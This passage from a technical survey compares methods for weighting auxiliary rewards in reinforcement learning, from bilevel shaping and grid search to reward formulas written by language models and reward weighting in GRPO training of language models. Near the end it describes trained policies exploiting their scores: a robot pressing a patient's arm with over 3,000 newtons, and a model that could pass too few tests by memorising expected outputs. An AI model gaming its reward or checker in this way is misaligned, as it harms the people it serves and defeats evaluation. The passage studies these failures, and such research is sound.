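Neither paper compares its method with a thorough search over fixed weights on these robots. Naive shaping tests only one fixed weight, which performs poorly with both auxiliary rewards. The experiments show that learning the weight is better than keeping a bad one, but a designer who saw the robot standing still would change the weight. The comparison is also needed because a single learned weight beat the state-dependent ones in the cart-pole test.

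The bilevel methods also bring settings of their own. For HalfCheetah, Gupta and colleagues list three settings for REINFORCE: the learning rate, the optimiser and the batch size. BARFI adds eight more that were in use:

- the learning rate and penalty for the reward parameters
- the size of the store of old episodes
- the number of warm-up episodes
- the number of new episodes and of policy updates per round
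- the scale η and the number of terms in the Neumann series

So the designer has to choose eight numbers to learn one. Gupta and colleagues searched over several values for most of them. The ranges they give for the six settings that are neither learning rates nor penalties allow 2,592 combinations. They usually ran around 10 random seeds per sweep and later narrowed the ranges.

This is less of a problem if the same settings work everywhere. All four environments used three new episodes and 15 policy updates per round, with a fifth-order Neumann series, and three of the four used the same η. A designer could probably keep those values and tune the rest. The outer learning rate, however, ranged from 0.001 in CartPole to 0.0625 in MountainCar, though part of the difference comes from how each task represents its states.

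BiPaRS has fewer settings, but its outer learning rate also matters. In cart-pole, Hu and colleagues needed a rate 50 times higher for harmful rewards. For the meta-gradient versions in MuJoCo, their appendix gives the rate as 0.001 in the text but 0.0005 in the table, which makes those results harder to reproduce.

At equal numbers of episodes, BARFI's policy gets about five times as many updates as plain REINFORCE's, regardless of how the weights change. BARFI reuses old episodes to make 15 policy updates for every three new ones, while plain REINFORCE normally makes one update per episode. A fixed-weight baseline that reused old episodes in the same way would remove this advantage.

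The step count for BiPaRS is similarly ambiguous. Each round uses one batch of experience for the policy and another for the weights, and Hu and colleagues don't state whether the 3.2 million steps include both. If they include only the policy batches, BiPaRS used twice as much experience as the baselines.

### What the same budget would buy

Gupta and colleagues report using 15 to 16 CPU-years in total (one CPU-year is one processor thread running for a year). GridWorld and CartPole took about 3 each, MountainCar about 4 and HalfCheetah 5 to 6. They do not give the time for a single run, so we must assume one to estimate how many fixed-weight runs the same compute would allow. The table uses the lower figures of 5 CPU-years (43,800 hours) for HalfCheetah and 15 CPU-years (131,400 hours) for all four environments.

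| Assumed time per run | Runs for 5 CPU-years | Weights tested, 15 runs each | Runs for 15 CPU-years | Weights tested, 15 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 4,380 | 292 | 13,140 | 876 |
| 24 hours | 1,825 | 121 | 5,475 | 365 |
| 100 hours | 438 | 29 | 1,314 | 87 |

Even if each run took 100 hours, the HalfCheetah budget would be enough to test 29 values of the one weight that mattered, far more than tuning it requires, with as many trials per value as in the published experiment.

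These totals are higher than the computation a designer would need to apply BARFI once, though, because they cover the whole research project. A rough count of the work in one run is more useful. For every three new HalfCheetah episodes, BARFI computes 15 policy gradients and one outer gradient, which requires five products with the Hessian. If each product takes as long as two ordinary gradients, and every calculation uses one episode, all this takes roughly as long as 30 gradients. Plain REINFORCE needs three for the same episodes, so BARFI would do about 10 times as much gradient work. The difference in total time is smaller if the simulator is slow.

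By this estimate, one BARFI run takes as much computing time as several fixed-weight runs, perhaps as many as 10, but uses no more experience than one of them. So the case for BARFI is strongest where experience is hard to collect, for example on a physical robot that wears out or needs supervision. In a fast simulator with one or two global weights, trying several values is simpler and probably takes less computing time.

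### Grid search and early stopping

Grid search trains an agent with every combination of a few chosen weights and keeps the combination that gives the highest primary return. It needs no gradient through training and works with any learning algorithm. The designer can include zero among the weights to learn whether the auxiliary reward helps at all. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

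The number of runs grows quickly with the number of weights. With 10 values for each weight and five runs per combination, one weight takes 50 runs, two take 500 and four take 50,000. Searching for state-dependent weights is impractical unless the designer can group the states. In the partly wrong grid, for instance, a designer who knew where the hint was wrong could use one weight near the start and another near the goal. Without that knowledge, the designer would have to search over 16 coefficients for the auxiliary weight alone. Learning by gradient has an advantage when there are this many coefficients, but the published robot experiments did not test that advantage.

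The best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the chosen weight performs. If 10 weights were equally good and each had one run, the best score would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. The designer should therefore train again with the chosen weight and new random seeds before comparing it with anything else.

Fixed weights also cannot adapt during training, although an auxiliary reward may help at first and get in the way later. BiPaRS and BARFI can lower its weight as the agent improves, whereas a grid search would have to cover schedules as well as values to do the same.

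Online selection reduces the time spent training agents on bad candidate rewards. ORSO (Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization) takes this approach, choosing the reward while agents are training. A simple way to do this is to train an agent on each of 16 candidates for one-sixteenth of a full run, keep the better half, double their cumulative training time, and repeat until one has completed a full run. This takes the equivalent of three full runs instead of 16.

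Online selection has the same short-horizon bias as BiPaRS, so it may eliminate a weight that helps only late in training. On a large grid where no candidate has yet reached the goal, all the scores are zero and the first elimination is random. Online selection is the better choice when the designer has a moderate number of candidate rewards and early progress predicts the final result reasonably well.

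### Populations and evolution

Population-based training runs many agents at once, each with its own weights. Periodically, agents that do badly copy the policy and weights of agents that do well, and then change the weights slightly at random. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) used this to learn rewards for important events in a capture-the-flag version of the shooter game Quake III, and their agents reached human-level play. Hu and colleagues call this perhaps the work most similar to their own.

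The weights change as the agents train, so a population finds a schedule rather than a single fixed value. It can also tune ordinary settings such as the learning rate, which implicit differentiation cannot do. Training 20 agents takes 20 times the computation and experience of training one, although the waiting time is about the same. The method suits teams with many machines, a fast simulator and at most a few dozen numbers to tune.

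*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* presents GERS, a bilevel method that uses CMA-ES for the outer level. This evolution strategy tries 60 sets of reward parameters at a time and learns which parameters should change together.

The reward in GERS has the form

r(s, a) + ν · x(s, a)

where x lists the robot's sensor readings and torques, and ν holds one coefficient for each. So the method doesn't weight a designer's hint. It builds an extra reward out of raw measurements and judges it by how well the policy copes with unfamiliar physics. The policy trains on a robot with standard settings, and the outer level scores it on 25 versions with altered physical properties such as mass, friction or gravity. It sees only the total reward from those versions, never the states or actions, so a policy gradient for them is impossible.

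The table gives the average return on 100 further versions that GERS never used, with standard deviations over five trials. Domain randomisation, the usual remedy, trains one policy directly on the standard robot and all 25 altered ones.

| Task | PPO on the standard robot | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
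| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS outperformed PPO in every test and performed about as well as domain randomisation, despite much less exposure to varied environments. But it needed far more steps. After an initial 30 million training steps, a full search trains 60 candidates in each of 100 generations for 81,920 steps each, or about 492 million steps in total. Domain randomisation used 50 million. Every candidate also ran 100 validation episodes, which add another 600 million steps in HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

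It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the reward. After each generation, all the new candidates continue from the policy with the best validation score. The final policy therefore comes from up to 100 successive rounds of picking the best of 60 candidates, which could improve the scores even if every candidate had trained on the original reward. The paper acknowledges this problem and proposes a comparison with such a run as future work. Its tasks all have dense rewards, so it offers no evidence about sparse ones.

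An evolutionary outer level is the right choice when the primary score comes from a black-box system, such as a customer's private network. It also suits non-differentiable inner algorithms. Like other evolution strategies, it is better at tuning a few parameters than a weight for every state-action pair.

### Requirements and human preferences

If torque must stay low, because the motors would overheat or a person stands nearby, a constrained method such as RCPO is better than either bilevel method. The designer states the limit in physical units, which is usually easier than choosing a weight, and the method finds the weight that enforces it. A bilevel method would remove the penalty as soon as the penalty reduced the primary return. Constraints are little use for hints such as "go through the centre", where the designer doesn't care whether the agent complies.

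Weighting methods need the designer to supply an auxiliary reward. ROSA is designed for cases where the designer has none, and uses a separate player to build the shaping reward from scratch. This adds a second learner, whose rewards keep changing while the first learner adapts to them. Building the reward from scratch also makes no use of a good auxiliary reward when the designer has one.

All of these methods need a primary reward that measures success. Where people can recognise good behaviour but can't score it, they can compare examples instead. After their user study, Muslimani and colleagues replaced the human tuner with gradient steps on a smooth version of the alignment score. Let G_1 and G_2 be the returns that the learned reward gives to the preferred and the rejected clip. The method maximises the average of

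tanh( α (G_1 − G_2) )

where α sets how sharply the score responds to differences. Because tanh never exceeds 1 in size, one mislabelled pair can only do limited damage. Rewards learned this way matched or outperformed those from the usual loss function in Lunar Lander and two simulated-robot tasks. The search for the reward needs no policy training at all, but it also never checks whether an agent can learn from the result. A reward can rank every clip correctly and still be too sparse to train on.

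### Rewards written by language models

A designer may also choose the wrong reward terms, which no set of weights can fully fix. Recent systems ask a language model to write the reward as a short program, train agents on several versions and show the model the results so it can revise the reward. In one round of Eureka, one such system, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. After a million training steps with each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

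*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods on simulated robots, with the same amount of policy training for each. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other five methods were hard to tell apart. The paper also tests 30 individual design choices, of which only four clearly helped. These were simple, such as keeping the policy from when it earned the most reward in training, or giving the language model a summary of the results.

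Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. The paper says this is probably because most of the generated programs are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the coefficients. A language model is an inefficient way to tune coefficients. It would make sense to have it propose the terms and to set the weights with a numerical method, such as a search or an outer gradient.

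The benchmark implements 14 published methods, none of which differentiates through policy training. Adding BiPaRS, BARFI and a plain search over fixed weights would provide the comparison missing from the original papers. Every method would receive the same reward terms and the same total number of training steps, including the steps used to choose its settings.

Such a benchmark would still have the faults of its scores. Two raters watched 67 policies trained for tasks with a simulated humanoid. Nine had earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Using the same score as the primary reward in a bilevel method would not have discouraged this either.

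## Weighting several rewards in language-model training

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The primary reward is often 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is sparse, so developers add auxiliary rewards for correct formatting or visible reasoning steps. They may also reward brevity, because long answers are expensive. According to *SmartThinker* (2026), most GRPO-based methods for shortening a model's reasoning add a length reward to the accuracy reward with a fixed coefficient.

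These extra rewards can count as much as the reward for solving the task. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on school mathematics problems with three basic rewards. The model had to put its reasoning and its answer between four tags. A perfectly formatted response with a badly wrong number earned 5 points for formatting and lost 1.5 for the number, for a total of 3.5. A response with the correct number but one missing tag earned 3 points for the number and 0.5 for formatting, so it also scored 3.5, provided the checker could still read the number.

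The usual training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one a reward. It computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then uses the advantage to make every token in that answer more or less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a weight. Suppose all the answers in a group are wrong and half of them have the right format. Only the format reward then differs between answers, so the division cancels its weight. The well-formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. Making a positive weight smaller therefore helps only in groups that mix right and wrong answers.

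Such mixed groups can be rare. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 short programming tasks with four answers per group. With only a right-or-wrong reward, 74% of the groups had no differences in reward and so contributed nothing to training. If they had added a format reward, even with a tiny weight, it alone would have determined the updates from any of those groups where the format varied.

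### A model that writes reward formulas

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, revised in October 2026, search for a whole formula instead of a list of weights. Their method, DERL, repeats four steps:

1. A small language model, the proposer, writes eight formulas. It can use only the names of the reward components, numbers, brackets and arithmetic signs.
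2. Each formula serves as the reward in a separate GRPO run, which trains a policy on 80% of the training tasks.
3. Each trained policy attempts the remaining 20%, and its success rate becomes the formula's validation score. A formula that fails to run scores zero.
4. A GRPO update makes the proposer more likely to write formulas that scored above the average of the eight.

With ψ for the proposer's parameters, f for a formula and v(f) for its validation score, the outer gradient is

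∇_ψ E[ v(f) ] = E[ v(f) · ∇_ψ log π_ψ(f) ]

This is an ordinary policy gradient in which the action is to write a formula and the reward is the result of an entire training run. Because DERL does not differentiate through the policy's training, it can make discrete changes, such as replacing a sum with a product, which BiPaRS and BARFI cannot. The drawback is that it gets only one noisy number from each run.

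DERL has two versions. DERL-base starts every policy from the same original model and keeps the best formula from the last round of proposals. DERL-full divides one training run into rounds, starts each round from the best policy of the previous one, and keeps one formula per round. Both versions finish by training a fresh policy on all the training tasks with the chosen formula or sequence of formulas.

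One test environment is ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands. Its reward has four components. The first, g₁, is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The agent also labels each action, for example as planning or exploration, and a simple rule scores whether the action fits its label. The averages of these scores over the first, middle and last third of the episode are g₂, g₃ and g₄. DERL found the formula

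g₁ + g₂ · (g₃/2) − g₄/3

Suppose the agent completes a task in six steps with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The averages for the three parts are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.25. The same steps without success would earn 0.25.

Under this formula, a success receives a reward of at least 0.67 and a failure at most 0.5, so every success in a GRPO group gets a higher advantage than every failure. However, the formula can still favour a policy that fails more often. A policy that receives 1.5 in 90% of episodes and fails in the rest has a higher expected reward than one that always succeeds but receives only 0.67 each time.

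The weights vary by phase of the episode but not by state. The product makes the weight on the middle third depend on how the first third went, but the formula is the same in a kitchen as in a bathroom. GRPO also gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so a good score in the first third reinforces whatever the agent did in the last third.

### Results on mathematics and household tasks

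Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K, and in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. ScienceWorld is a text-based world of elementary-school science tasks. They trained the mathematics models only on MATH. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its two right-hand columns cover types of task absent from training. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for the agent's steps.

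| Reward | MATH | GSM8K | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 59.1 | 82.9 | 29.7 | 10.9 |
| Outcome plus format | 56.8 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Average of all components | 54.9 | 83.6 | 30.5 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR | – | – | 56.3 | 26.5 |
| DERL-base | 60.5 | 83.2 | 65.0 | 30.1 |
| DERL-full | 60.9 | 84.1 | 76.4 | 31.3 |

On MATH, the four components check for a correct answer, a box around the answer, step markers such as "Step 1", and the correct answer appearing anywhere in the text. Averaging them lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points, possibly because the average can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. A wrong answer that is boxed, has step markers and mentions the correct answer along the way earns three quarters of the maximum, while a correct answer without a box or step markers earns only half. Under a formula that DERL found, g₁ + 0.5g₂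 + 0.1(g₃ + g₄), a wrong answer earns at most 0.7 and a correct one at least 1.1.

DERL beat the outcome reward on MATH by less than two points, averaged over three runs, so its main benefit there was avoiding the damage that the other combinations caused. A small fixed weight on the format checks might have avoided that damage too, but the mathematics baselines don't include that setup.

The gain in ALFWorld is much larger. Over four runs, the 95% confidence interval on new task types was 61–69% for DERL-base and 26–35% for the average of all components. On familiar task types, the average did almost as well as DERL-base, with overlapping intervals, so the choice of formula mattered most when the agent had to generalise.

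DERL-full's best result was on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, where it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 48% for DERL-base, although both final policies trained for about equally long. Changing the formula between rounds may have helped, but so may restarting training twice. Restarting at the same points with an unchanged formula would separate the two effects.

### Is the search worth its cost?

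Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer helps by comparing three searches on GSM8K, each with eight formulas in each of seven rounds. Random search drew formulas from the untrained proposer. A second search gave GPT-4o, a much larger model, the previous round's formulas and their scores and asked it to improve on them. The final policies solved 76.5% of test problems with random search, 77.2% with GPT-4o and 79.2% with DERL, compared with 75.8% with the outcome reward alone.

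The average for DERL's policies rose from 75.1% in the first round to 78.3% in the last, while the average for GPT-4o's policies stayed between 76.2% and 77.0% in every round. This is good evidence that the proposer learned from the scores. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might write better formulas without any training.

The log of an ALFWorld run is less encouraging, because the best validation score hardly changed over the first four rounds, from 0.895 to 0.898. The average score rose from 0.44 to 0.87, mainly because the proposer stopped writing formulas that crashed or penalised success. Scores were also noisy, as the example formula g₁ + g₂ · (g₃/2) − g₄/3 scored 0.859 in the second round and 0.898 in the fourth.

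The formula that scored 0.895 in the first round was a strange one:

g₁ · (g₂ + 2g₃/3) + g₄ − 4(g₂ − 1) − 2

The formula gives a reward of 0.67 for a success with perfect step scores, but 3 for a failure with the worst scores early on and perfect ones at the end. The agent still learned to complete almost 90% of the validation tasks, probably because success never lowers the reward if the step scores stay the same. A high validation success rate is therefore poor evidence that a formula describes the task well.

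Cheng and colleagues also tested DERL with altered components on GSM8K. When they reversed the format component so that it penalised correct formatting, the proposer gave it a negative coefficient, much as BiPaRS did with the harmful cart-pole reward. Accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 79.2% for the original components and 75.8% for the outcome reward. Removing one component at a time gave 77.9% to 78.9%. The reversed component carries the same information as the original, so this test doesn't show how well DERL would work with a component that is right on some problems and wrong on others.

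The search takes a lot of compute because DERL-base trains between 40 and 128 policies before the final one. These runs are shorter than a full run, so the table converts them to full-run equivalents by the number of epochs (passes through the training tasks).

| Tasks | Search runs | Length of each, as a share of a full run | Equivalent full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 128 | 40% | 51 |
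| ScienceWorld | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 67% | 43 |

DERL-full needs the equivalent of eight full runs, plus the final one. Writing four formulas per round instead of eight halves the compute for either version, and it did not lower DERL-base's accuracy on GSM8K. A search over eight fixed weights would also take eight full runs.

The outcome reward had no comparable tuning budget, which can greatly affect results. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports 1,668 runs on six models with equal budgets for every method. One reward scored each reasoning step by sampling continuations from it, which used 91% of all the tokens generated. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward beat plain GRPO at equal numbers of updates but finished 7.8 percentage points behind it at equal training time. Its gains came early in training, and plain GRPO with twice the initial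 learning rate came within half a point of them. DERL's components are rules that take little compute, so its added compute comes from the search, but the outcome reward's learning rate should be tuned with a comparable budget.

Ahmadi and colleagues ran a search that needed less compute, about 40 hours on one graphics card. A language model wrote 50 extra rewards over five rounds, and they added each one to the three basic rewards for a short GRPO run. The best combination raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.609 to 0.795 on GSM8K. Five rewards drawn at random from the candidates cut it to 0.047, so adding rewards without testing them can ruin training. However, they ranked the candidates on the same test problems they used for the final scores, so chance differences between the 50 candidates may explain some of the 0.19 gain, though probably not all of it.

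### Changing the weights during training

Other methods adjust the weights within a single training run, which takes far less compute than a search. Most of them don't use the primary reward to evaluate the weights, so they can increase the weight on an auxiliary reward that hurts performance on the task.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give answers that are correct, short and clear. After each batch, their gradient-based method updates the weight w_i of each objective by

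w_i ← w_i · exp( c · ∇J_i · Σ_k ∇J_k )

and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here ∇J_i is the policy gradient for objective i alone, c is a step size, and the product of the two gradients is an inner product. The rule resembles the one-step outer gradient for a global weight, except that the sum of all the objectives takes the place of the primary return.

That substitution is reasonable if the designer values every objective equally, but it fails when one of the rewards is misleading. In the two-action example, with both actions equally likely, the primary gradient is 0.25 and the misleading reward's gradient is −0.5, so their sum is −0.25. The inner product with this sum is −0.0625 for the primary reward's gradient and +0.125 for the misleading one's, so the rule shifts weight towards the misleading reward. Using the primary gradient instead of the sum would give −0.125 for the misleading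 reward and lower its weight.

In the GRPO experiment, the model trained with changing weights was about as accurate (83.6%) as those trained with fixed weights, but its answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831 to 861. In another set of experiments in the same paper, which used a constant learning rate, fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity reached 83.7% accuracy, also with 650 tokens. The training settings may therefore matter as much as the changing weights.

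Lu and colleagues also propose multiplying the whole reward by a larger factor when the model reaches a new best trade-off between the objectives. Under standard GRPO this should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that all the answers share. Reported accuracies with and without it still differ by up to 1.8 points, which roughly indicates the noise between runs.

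*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights without gradients, making each weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation in the current batch divided by its mean. A reward that nearly every answer earns varies little and gets a small weight, so training concentrates on what the model hasn't yet learned.

Suppose one reward is the usual right-or-wrong check and the other is pure noise, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. When the model solves 1% of problems, the method gives the check 95% of the weight, as a designer would want. When the model solves 90%, the check gets only 37% and the noise gets the rest, because the method weights rewards by how much they vary, whether or not that variation is informative.

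In a test on tool use, where the model must call software functions correctly, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 training steps and the method shifted weight to the format reward. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 33.5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% in a 3-billion-parameter model. These gains are small, but the method adds almost no computation.

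*FedMOA* (2026) raises an objective's weight when the objective's gradient points in a similar direction to its gradient from the previous update. The paper calls this signal a hypergradient, but the signal does not include the primary return, so a format reward that steadily pushes in the wrong direction would gain weight.

### Bilevel methods that learn something other than weights

Several papers apply bilevel optimisation to language models, but their outer levels learn a reward model or written feedback instead of weights on existing rewards.

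Zeng and colleagues tested their Hessian-free method by training a small language model to write cheerful tweets. The outer level learned a reward model from comparisons between pairs of tweets, and the inner level trained the language model on that reward. Both models were four-layer transformers. A rule-based program that scores the sentiment of a text replaced human judges.

Their method reached a clearly better sentiment score than the standard procedure, which fits the reward model first and then freezes it. This supports updating the reward as the policy changes. However, the experiment set the entropy bonus to zero, so it didn't test the shrinking bonus that the convergence proof relies on. The same sentiment program supplied both the preferences and the final score, so a model that learned to exploit the program would still have scored well.

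*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* introduces Bi-NAC, which trains two language models together. The actor answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, and the actor answers again. Both models receive a reward of 1 if the second answer is correct. The critic's update also compares the current actor with one that has adapted further to the critic's comments.

On 500 problems from MATH, one-billion-parameter models trained with Bi-NAC reached 46.6% accuracy. Training both models without the bilevel term gave 41.8%, training only the actor with fixed, generic feedback gave 39.6%, and GRPO without feedback gave 36.6%. The bilevel term accounts for 4.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about three points if the two results are independent. The ten-point gain over GRPO is much more convincing.

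Bi-NAC is also a mild case of bilevel optimisation, because both levels maximise the same reward. The best critic for a fully adapted actor is therefore the critic from the best actor-critic pair, and the two levels' objectives never conflict as they do with a misspecified auxiliary reward.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes a bilevel method whose inner loop trains policies on individual tasks, but the published algorithm has no such loop. It fits a shaping function to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, freezes it, and only then trains a policy. The outer level therefore uses no information about how a policy responds to the reward, so the method is closer to fitting a second reward model than to bilevel optimisation.

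The paper's claim that its shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also fails. Without discounting, the token-by-token shaping terms add up to the potential of the complete answer minus the potential of the prompt. Chu's proof relies on this total being independent of the policy, but the total depends on the answer, which the policy generates. Setting the potential of every complete answer to zero would repair the proof, but all answers to a prompt would then get the same total, which GRPO would cancel. The reported improvement over GRPO, from 84.3% to 90.8% on a chat benchmark, must therefore come from shaping that favours some answers over others, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

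### State-dependent weights and flawed checkers

None of these methods learns state-dependent weights on auxiliary rewards by following an outer gradient. Such weights could be useful because step-by-step formatting may help a model with long calculations but hinder it on questions that need one quick insight.

*Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) comes closest to learning state-dependent weights on auxiliary rewards. Distillation trains one model to imitate another. This method calculates how the weight on each token's imitation loss would affect the reward after one optimiser step, and adjusts the weight accordingly. It uses the one-step outer gradient of BiPaRS with a separate weight for every token, but it weights an imitation loss instead of an auxiliary reward. It calculates the effects for all tokens together, so the computation a one-step gradient requires need not rule out state-dependent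 weights in large models.

GRPO's normalisation is a bigger obstacle. If a group's answers are all wrong and differ only in format, changing a positive weight shared by the whole group doesn't change the advantages, so the one-step outer gradient from that group is zero. On hard problems, most groups may be like this. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation would let the weight affect the advantages again. The outer level could then learn from such groups if the updated model solved some of the problems used for the outer gradient.

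There is also little evidence about what happens when a model can game the validation score. DERL uses the same kind of success check in its reward and its validation score. In a programming task with too few tests, for instance, a model could pass by memorising the expected outputs. A formula that led the model to this trick sooner would get a high validation score, and the proposer would learn to write more formulas like it.

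An experiment could test directly whether the outer search worsens exploitation of a flawed checker. It would use a checker with a known flaw at both levels and train policies with the outcome reward alone, a fixed sum of rewards and a learned formula. The final policies would then be graded with a sound checker that was not used at either level.
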